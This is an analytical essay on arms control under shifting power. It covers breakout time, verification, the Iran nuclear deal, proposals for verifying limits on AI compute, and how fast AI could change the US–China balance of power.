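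Both governments kept observing the freeze after it expired in 1977, while they negotiated its successor. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. In 1983 American satellites found a large, unfinished Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Large radars took so long to build that the United States could discover one and protest years before it added to Soviet defences.

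### What the cases suggest about pace

The table again gives the rising state's share of the two countries' combined total. The naval figures include the fleets listed in the Washington treaty and the unfinished ships at their planned size. The other figures are rounded from later estimates of the two arsenals.

| Measure | Rising state | Share at start | Share at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
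| Capital-ship tonnage, 1921–1925 (planned) | United States | 46% | 59–66% | 3–5 |
| Atomic bombs, 1946–1950 | Soviet Union | 0% | under 2% | 0.4 |
| Land-based long-range missiles, 1964–1972 | Soviet Union | 20% | 60% | 5 |

By this measure, the rivals reached agreement during the two fast shifts and failed during the slow one. But weapon counts are a poor measure of relative power. The first few Soviet bombs ended the American monopoly, whereas the thousandth missile added little to the power of a country that could already destroy its rival. The negotiators in Washington and Moscow were limiting large numbers of weapons, each of which took years to build and made only a small difference. They could set almost any limit, and a few months of cheating by one side would have done the other little harm.

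In these cases, an agreement therefore seems more likely when power changes in small steps and a state needs a long time to undo a limit. This is a narrower claim than that a slower shift makes agreement easier. The time available to negotiate matters less. In the Baruch negotiations, the negotiators had plenty of time before the balance of power changed, but the rising state could gain more by waiting than by signing.

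Equality explains the results about as well as step size does. The United States in 1922 and the Soviet Union in 1972 agreed to limits that gave them at least rough equality with the leading power. In 1946, the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it had any bombs. The successful agreements also covered weapons outsiders could see, so we can't separate the effects of step size, equality and visibility with only three cases. Japan's acceptance of 60% suggests that equality isn't strictly necessary, but its leaders got the freeze on bases in return, and their successors abandoned the ratio.

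Rival states can fail to agree on limits even when the weapons are slow to build and easy to count. In 1912 Britain and Germany discussed limiting battleships, but the talks failed, largely because Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war.

None of the three negotiations shows that a limit prevented a war. Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace with larger navies, and fear of retaliation gave the superpowers a strong reason to avoid war even without SALT. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and the United States still did not attack before its nuclear monopoly ended. Chadefaux's model explains how rivals could use a limit to avoid a preventive war, but the clearest evidence for it would be wars that never came close to starting, which are hard to distinguish from wars that nobody intended to fight.

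## Verification and warning time

The Washington naval treaty did not need inspections because battleships took so long to build that rivals had time to notice cheating and start ships of their own. The speed of a shift in power therefore affects an agreement in a second way, which Fearon's model leaves out. Verification, or checking that each party is keeping the agreement, protects a country only if it exposes cheating before the cheater gains an advantage.

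### The breakout-time condition

Breakout time is the time a state would need, after it starts to break an agreement, to gain the advantage that the agreement exists to prevent. In that time its rival has to detect the violation, decide what to do and carry out a response that works. The agreement is safe for the rival if

$$T_{\text{breakout}} > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{respond}}.$$

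In an invented example, a rival takes four months to detect cheating, two to decide what to do and two to respond, for a total of eight. If breakout takes nine months, the rival finishes with a month to spare. If faster technology halves the breakout time to four and a half months, the cheater succeeds two weeks after the rival finds out, while the rival's government is still deciding. Better technology may help the inspectors too, but if detection and response also took half as long, the total would be five months, still longer than the breakout time, because politicians would need the same two months to decide.

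Governments can be slow to accuse a rival of cheating. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, warned in 1961 that a democracy might avoid admitting that a rival had cheated, since it would then have to pay for a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that the United States typically hesitates to call out violations because it wants to protect negotiations. In the Krasnoyarsk case, though, the American government accused the Soviet Union within a year of finding the radar.

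Detection also involves luck. Suppose inspectors have a 25% chance of catching a violation each month, and a response takes four months. With a nine-month breakout, they have five months to catch the cheater in time to respond, and a 76% chance of doing so. With a breakout of four and a half months, they have two weeks and a 13% chance. If the cheater gains 10 by succeeding and loses 5 by getting caught, cheating loses it about 1.4 on average in the first case and gains it about 8 in the second. Inspections can therefore deter a cheater without being certain to catch it, but only if inspectors have enough time.

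### Buying a year in Iran

An agreement can lengthen breakout time by removing the equipment a cheater would need. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, the United States and five other powers did this in return for relief from sanctions. For Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the work of building the bomb itself. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two or three months, and they wanted to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years.

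Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The deal therefore limited both Iran's centrifuges and the enriched uranium they could start from. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them, all of an old design. It could enrich to no more than 3.67%, and it reduced its stockpile of enriched uranium by about 98%, to 300 kg. It also stopped enriching uranium at Fordow, a site inside a mountain, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete.

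Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the enrichment plants, the uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. To cheat in secret, Iran would have had to duplicate the whole supply chain. It could delay access to a suspicious new site for up to 24 days, but other governments would still have had about eleven months of the year's warning to decide and respond.

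The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it reduced inspectors' access and started enriching to 60%. By July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

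On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites on 22 June. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran negotiated a memorandum in June. It called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). By 4 December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and CBS News' *Live Updates* quoted Trump as saying it would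 "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

IAEA inspectors still can't say where Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium is. The agency thinks it could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, which suggests that Iran is further from a bomb than it was. But inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, and without that level of access, nobody outside Iran can estimate its breakout time with much confidence.

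### Pace or politics?

The deal failed mainly over politics. The breakout-time condition still held when an American president withdrew the United States. Iran was about a year from having enough material for a bomb, and inspectors could have seen it start working toward one.

The critics' best argument against the deal was about pace. President Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that, after about thirteen years, breakout time could shrink almost to zero as the limits expired. Iran could have complied, waited and then expanded its programme legally. This resembles Krainin's slow power shift, in which a state may find it worth fighting to prevent a distant loss. But the US withdrawal in 2018 brought the loss forward, because Iran reached a breakout time of weeks several years before the deal would have allowed it.

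The two sides could also undo their parts of the bargain at different speeds. Iran had shipped away uranium and dismantled machines that took years to replace, while the United States had suspended sanctions, which a president could restore within months. So the deal was much better protected against an Iranian violation than against an American one.

The short breakout time probably made war more likely in 2025, since nobody could count on detecting a final dash for a bomb and stopping it within a week or two. But it doesn't explain why Israel attacked that June, because an American defence official had already put the breakout time at about twelve days in early 2023. Between then and the attack, Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's borders, and damaged Iran's air defences, which made an attack less risky.

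### Why states keep inspectors out

Iran said it refused inspections in November 2026 because inspectors could help its enemies. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), a deputy foreign minister suspected that the IAEA wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran also complained that a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear work might tempt inspectors to spy.

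Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is fear of what a rival could learn from inspections. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, they say, because a state can prove it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect. But a rival that inspects closely enough to catch cheating may also learn where to strike, which forces are weak or how to organise a coup. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

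Their model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. In an invented example that ignores discounting and the expense of arming, the two states have 100 to divide. Without a deal the monitoring state attacks, which leaves it with 70 and its rival with 20. A rival that managed to arm could expect 80. Since the monitoring state won't accept less than 70, it can offer at most 30 for compliance. In any month when the rival cheats, it has some chance of finishing its weapons before anyone can respond.

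| Chance of finishing in a month | Monthly chance of detection needed | Most that inspections can add to the monitoring state's 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 7 |
| 10% | 56% | 4 |
| 15% | 88% | 1 |

The middle column shows how good monitoring must be to make cheating unprofitable, without accounting for what inspections expose. The last column shows how much inspections can expose before the monitoring state would rather attack. If the rival could expel the inspectors and arm openly with a 5% chance of success, it would expect 23, so a deal can leave the monitoring state at most 77. If inspections raised the value of attacking above 77, the monitoring state would attack. Faster arming therefore makes a deal harder in two ways, because it requires closer inspection, which reveals more secrets, and lowers the amount that inspections can reveal without prompting an attack. Once the chance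 of finishing in a month exceeds one in six, even certain detection isn't enough.

That last result seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman, who say that if inspections revealed nothing else, a deal would be possible however quickly a state could gain from cheating. They reason that a state with perfect monitoring would immediately see its rival arming and could respond as well as it could without a deal. This is right if the state would have tolerated the arming without a deal. But a state that would have attacked immediately gives up that option when it signs, so it needs time to respond later. They mostly avoid this problem by assuming that each period in their model is short, with only a small chance that arming succeeds before the next.

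Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the visits that endangered him most, and Washington concluded that he was hiding weapons. Debs and Monteiro think inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that intrusive enough inspections could have proved it, but that Saddam had good reason to think he wouldn't survive them.

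Between the world wars, British admirals feared that inspections would reveal how few supplies they had, and ministers worried that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The powers agreed to limit warships but not armies or aircraft, because only limits on warships could work without inspectors.

Negotiators have sometimes eased the trade-off. In talks on medium-range missiles that began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. For the 1987 treaty, the negotiators settled on a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

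These cases support the theory, although they can't show how often the trade-off was decisive. Iran accepted very close inspection in 2015 but refused it at many of the same sites after the attacks. The danger of inspection depends both on the technology and on whether a government expects an attack. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying, but the IAEA is such a body and Iran no longer trusts it. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change within a country, such as a new leader or unrest, can make its rivals more willing to try arms control.

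### Can inspectors tell what AI is for?

A cargo ship and a battleship look different, but the same AI model may plan deliveries or air strikes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how this overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets when a technology is used throughout a country. Vaynman and Volpe say that arms control falls into a "dead zone" when both conditions hold.

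Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors of an AI model might need to see its code, its training data and how an army or a company uses it. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the common proposal for an "IAEA for AI".

Their alternative is a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put hidden digital marks in military systems, run them on separate chips and networks, or require that the systems' decisions be explainable. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy members' military AI. Companies would join to keep selling to governments. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could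 have cost it $600 million a year.

The cartel would do less than a limit on AI, because it would make military uses easier to count but let members keep building more capable systems. A rival might care most about a civilian model that an army could adopt in a few hours. Members could also leave the marks out of a secret system. Vaynman and Volpe accept in a footnote that cooperation works only if no member can keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, so their plan must also meet the breakout-time condition.

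In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already answered the 2023 version of this argument. They agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but they think a project to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Monitoring the data centres from outside would reveal little that rivals didn't already know, and a country could keep its military computing at other sites.

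They also argue that verification can be far from perfect, because racing is so dangerous that neither side would want to cheat on a partner that was complying. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. This result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If a government thought that was worth 9, it would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it thought racing alone was worth more than 10, it would race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

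Katzke and Futerman's point about satellites is strong for sites that haven't been built, since construction takes many months and is hard to hide. It is weaker for finished sites, because a data centre running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model from above, and its operator can switch between the two quickly. They also note that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many small sites or needed much less computing power.

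### Chips, data centres and training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has written one of the most detailed proposals. Its technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI since 2022, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility.

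Those limits are easier to understand as breakout times. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need for a run at the draft's limit and for one a hundred times larger, which is closer to the scale leading developers use.

| Hidden H100s | Run of 10²⁴ calculations | Run of 10²⁶ calculations |
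|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |

An agreement could therefore lengthen the warning time in AI, much as the 2015 nuclear deal did with Iran, by leaving a cheater with little equipment. But it would need to account for nearly all the chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Inspectors who knew where the chips were might still not know who was using them. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to train models on chips there.

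Breakout time would also shrink while the agreement was in force. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that trend continued, the project in the earlier invented example, which would take 10,000 hidden chips nine and a half months today, would take them less than five months by the middle of next year. A ban on large training runs would probably slow research into better methods, but nobody knows by how much.

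For this reason the MIRI draft would also ban some research, using whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to help enforce the ban. The research ban is the hardest part to verify, because a few people can work on an idea without a data centre. Inspectors would also learn more about a country's other secrets from checking this part than from checking any other.

### What exists and what is missing

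Governments already have several of the tools they would need to verify limits on AI. Satellites can find large data centres and the power lines that supply them. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones at the factory. Some chips can prove that they are running approved software, and in late 2025 Nvidia built an optional program that lets customers check where their chips are.

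Chips could record parts of an AI training run, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the calculations to check the record. Devices on the cables between chips could show whether thousands of them were working together. None of these methods yet lets one government confirm what a rival's chips are doing without seeing the rival's data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. It warns that engineers have yet to build or seriously test some of the technology. State intelligence services would also try much harder than ordinary thieves to defeat it.

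The time needed for the missing parts depends on how much access governments allow. The MIRI team thinks its draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. In a 2024 report, two of its researchers argued that inspectors inside data centres can often do the job of technology that doesn't exist yet. On that view, governments could begin checks as soon as they had let inspectors in and counted the chips. However, the United States and China have only started to talk about AI.

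Secure chips would take longer, because a new design commonly takes two years or more to reach customers and the old chips would still be in use. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips was growing about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, chips sold before the new design would still provide about a fifth of the total two years after its launch, which is at least four years after work on it began. If an agreement stopped the production of new chips, the old ones would remain the majority for much longer.

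The verification methods that can be put in place soonest are therefore the most intrusive. Sensors and secure chips could protect more secrets, as the missile-factory sensor did under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that treaty came seven years after the talks began. If governments expect AI to change the balance of power between them within a year or two, they would have to rely on intrusive inspections, which they are most likely to refuse.

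## How fast AI could change the balance between states

A government deciding whether to bargain needs to know how quickly its odds of winning a war could change. For AI, this depends on three speeds: how fast AI systems improve, how fast the gap between two countries' systems changes, and how fast a country with better AI turns it into military or economic power. AI can improve quickly in both countries without shifting the balance of power between them.

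### From a steady lag to a wider gap

Faster progress can still widen the gap, even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose capability doubles every four months and one country trails another by four months. The leader's systems are then always twice as capable. If capability doubles every month instead, the same lag makes them 16 times as capable. With a lag of $L$ months and a doubling time of $D$ months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

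$$2^{L/D}.$$

The table applies this to lags of four, seven and 14 months. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that these have been the shortest, average and longest gaps between American and Chinese models since 2023.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 14 months | 4 | 11 | 128 | 16,384 |

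The change from one column to another could happen quickly. Suppose a country's AI capability doubles every four months until its AI can do most AI research, and every month after that. The leader reaches that point four months before its rival. In those four months the leader's capability doubles four times and the rival's doubles once, so the lead grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16. The rival then speeds up too, and the lead stays at 16.

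If the acceleration later runs out, the leader slows down first. The follower has four more months of fast progress, which brings the lead back to a factor of 2. A burst of progress would then give the leader only a temporary advantage. A rival can accept this more easily than a lasting one, but the leader may want to use the advantage before it passes.

Both results assume that the follower can do whatever the leader did four months earlier. If the follower had too few chips to speed up, the lead would grow from 16 to 128 in the next four months. But if it stole the leader's best model, much of the lead could disappear almost immediately.

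### What the measures of progress show

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every six and a half months since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The best systems are now too capable for the test to measure well, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

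The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. By this measure, AI progress is fast but has not sped up again since 2024. The index is imprecise, however, and the score of 158 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a margin of error from 155 to 166.

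These scales don't measure power, and the same lead looks very different on each. If METR's measure doubles every four months, a seven-month lead is a factor of 3.4. On Epoch's index, it is a difference of about eight points (158 against 150). In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a version of the index on which eight points would be a factor of about 3,000, and they note that the size of such numbers depends on the scale they chose.

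An army's strength doesn't rise in proportion to the quality of its AI model. A model that plans deliveries much better than a rival's adds little if the army is short of trucks. But a small difference between models could matter a great deal if it let one country's AI find a flaw in the other's military networks that the other's AI could not find.

### The gap between the United States and China

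American companies have developed every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Epoch AI has more recently compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. It found that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, so this is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

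At 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months of progress rather than four. A lag in months usually measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. The follower may need longer than that to match today's best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already at 60.

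Other estimates range from almost no gap to eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, eight months behind and said the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, and that the centre probably has a political agenda. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed". In March, the best American model led by 2.7%.

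The disagreement is smaller than it looks. On Epoch's index, a 2.7% lead at a score of 156 would be about four points, or three to four months of progress. Stanford used a different scale, but the example shows that a lead that looks negligible as a percentage can look important when measured in months.

Public tests may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train their models to do well on those tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies hosted the open models for the private tests, and these companies don't always run the models at full quality. None of these comparisons covers models that companies have built but not released.

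The gap also changes with each major release. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind two American models (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). It was a clear step up from earlier Chinese models. Together, these estimates suggest that China is probably four to eight months behind and that the gap may be growing slowly, though not nearly as fast as AI is improving.

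The difference in computing power is larger and may last longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%, although those clusters made up only a minority of the world's total. A country with more chips can train better models and run more copies of them.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the two advantages in a rough estimate of how much AI research a country's AI systems can do. They multiply the number of copies the country can run by a factor for quality. By this formula, an eight-point lead is equivalent to having 3 to 11 times as many chips. With five times as many chips as well, the United States could get roughly 17 to 55 times as much research out of its AI systems as China. The estimate for quality combines two older studies, so even this wide range may be wrong, and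 the formula doesn't measure how well either country would fight.

### Whether AI research can feed itself

The leading state's advantage would grow fastest if AI research done by AI sped up AI progress without limit. AI companies report signs of such a speedup. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that its models made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic says each engineer added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

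Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no people or chips. In their model, this happens when a one-point gain on Epoch's index leads to enough extra research to add at least one more point. They estimate that 15% more research makes AI algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

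To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Anthropic models released more than a year apart. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If engineers have since become four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

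The estimate of 9% is more likely to be too high than too low as an average for the period, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineering is only part of research. But the gain per point seems to be increasing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average is. The threshold is also uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. If effort had grown ninefold to produce the same progress, each point would have to add about 31% to reach the threshold.

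Even if AI starts to speed up its own development in a self-sustaining loop, the loop might not last. Researchers may need more computing power to test new ideas, and the easiest improvements may run out. AI could also improve rapidly in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but much more slowly in messier work. The gap in benchmark scores would then widen much more than the balance of power would shift.

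Forecasters disagree about how soon a large acceleration could come. In August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if AI could do the research this requires, the research might not keep accelerating.

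### Why nuclear weapons may limit any lead

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a very large lead in AI is unlikely to let one country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He reasons that a state once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy the cities first, so even a much stronger enemy can't safely invade it. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by much larger powers.

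Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute may win a nuclear crisis even if its army is weaker. Economic growth from AI would therefore do little to help a country seize territory that a nuclear rival considers vital.

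To escape this situation, a country would need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that AI could make either possible. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. If the rival had 100 weapons and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one independently, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

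Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions either. Even a very capable AI would have to model thousands of steps that had never been tested together, so a leader would have little reason to trust its estimate of the odds of success. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems might work only temporarily, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the systems recovered. The rival could also cut those systems off from outside networks.

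Missile defence has similar problems. An attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. If missile defences became almost perfect, a country could smuggle small nuclear weapons across the border or send them by sea. Russia, for example, developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon partly because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on the weaker country having equally good AI, because many of these countermeasures would work without it.

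Fearon allows several exceptions. If AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders, the rival's nuclear weapons might not protect it. AI could also help a country fight a non-nuclear state, or a nuclear state over territory that matters less to that state. He thinks China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A country that could secretly shut down its rival's military communications while protecting its own might also gain a large advantage, at least briefly.

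### Whether a lead could become decisive

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney sets out the case that an intelligence explosion could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Once a country had automated AI research, its small lead could grow quickly, because chips and algorithms still have enormous room to improve. The country could use that lead to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, then build an economic, industrial and finally military advantage, perhaps with entirely new weapons.

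Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its government or its status as a great power if only the United States had superintelligence. Delaney treats what Chinese leaders would believe as closely related to, but separate from, what would actually happen. The main reason for doubt, which Fearon gives, is that even an early superintelligence would probably miss some of a rival's nuclear weapons, possibly dozens.

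A country could therefore have a decisive advantage and still suffer heavy losses if it used it. Delaney separates a decisive advantage, which makes victory nearly certain, from an "overwhelming" one, which also lets the country win with almost no losses. A leader with only a decisive advantage might still lose several cities, which is a strong reason not to attack.

Part of the disagreement is about what losing would mean. Fearon's argument is strongest on invasion and the survival of a government, and weaker on status, because a country could keep its nuclear weapons while a rival came to dominate world trade, technology and most international disputes. The weaker country could threaten nuclear war, but few governments would believe that threat over a trade agreement.

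The other main disagreement is about how to reason about AI far beyond any that exists. Fearon argues that no sensible policy is possible if we let ourselves imagine superintelligence having any ability at all, so it is better to ask what even superintelligence could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict a general's private coin toss. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

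The comparison is a good reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is. Fearon's limits are more useful for planning because they are tied to specific steps an attacker would have to complete. They are least reassuring if AI improves faster than a country can adapt. A government can disconnect its command systems or disperse its launchers fairly quickly, but new submarines take years to build.

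Karl Mueller, who studies military strategy at RAND, adds in the same volume that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government might fear a disarming strike that would never have worked. An expected power shift can cause war even if the shift never happens, so Fearon could be right about the weapons and the danger of a preventive attack could still remain.

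### What slows or reverses a lead

An AI system can design a new drone in a day, but an army still has to buy the parts, build a factory, test the drone and train its soldiers. Fearon expects disagreements among organisations to slow these steps as much as engineering problems do. He thinks the greatest military benefit may go to the country that best uses AI to reform its arms industry, and that success at this will depend more on the country's government and society than on the AI itself. Mueller assumes that militaries and major economies would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

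Those delays are longer than China's current lag in AI. If China is eight months behind and the United States needs three years to put a new weapon into service, China will have the same AI capability well before the first American weapon is ready. The lead would still matter if the United States started building earlier or could build more, but better AI alone would not guarantee it a period of military superiority. Cyberattacks are an exception, because a country can use new software within hours.

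An important part of the case for a decisive advantage is that AI could shorten the delays by designing factories and running robots. But those factories also need land, materials and electricity, and local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A country would probably have to build a lot before AI could greatly speed up construction.

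Espionage could end a lead even faster than ordinary competition. If China stole the best American model, it would match the United States in quality without spending months developing an equivalent. It would still have fewer chips to run the model on, so the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage in quantity. Delaney thinks that might be enough to keep China behind. Rendall and colleagues cite other researchers who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

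A rival can also wait for the technology to spread. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. Open-weight models make this easier for every country. A country that imports a technology can gain more from it on the battlefield than the countries that developed it. The drones that helped Azerbaijan retake Nagorno-Karabakh, for example, came largely from Turkey and Israel.

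### A range for the shift

Depending on how the three speeds combine, the shift in relative power could be anywhere from almost zero to far too fast for a bargain. The table gives four possibilities for two evenly matched countries. The figures for the two largest shifts are illustrations rather than forecasts. For comparison, in the base case of Fearon's model of preventive war, the rising state can gain about 5.6 points per period without causing war.

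| What happens | What it requires | Change in the leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| The gap holds | The follower stays four to eight months behind and both countries adopt AI at a similar pace | Close to zero |
| A temporary lead | AI research speeds up, then slows, or the follower steals the results | A jump that mostly disappears within about a year |
| A lasting lead | The follower has too few chips to catch up, and the leader rebuilds its forces around AI | 30 points over five to ten years, or 3–6 points a year |
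| A decisive advantage | The acceleration continues, the follower can't copy it, and the leader can neutralise nuclear weapons | 50 points over one or two years, or 25–50 points a year |

The evidence in late 2026 fits the first possibility best. The gap between the United States and China has been fairly steady, AI research probably can't yet sustain its own acceleration, and armies adopt new technology slowly. That could change within a year or two if each new model adds more to research than the last one did. A decisive advantage seems much less likely than the other possibilities because it requires several unlikely things to happen together, but nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

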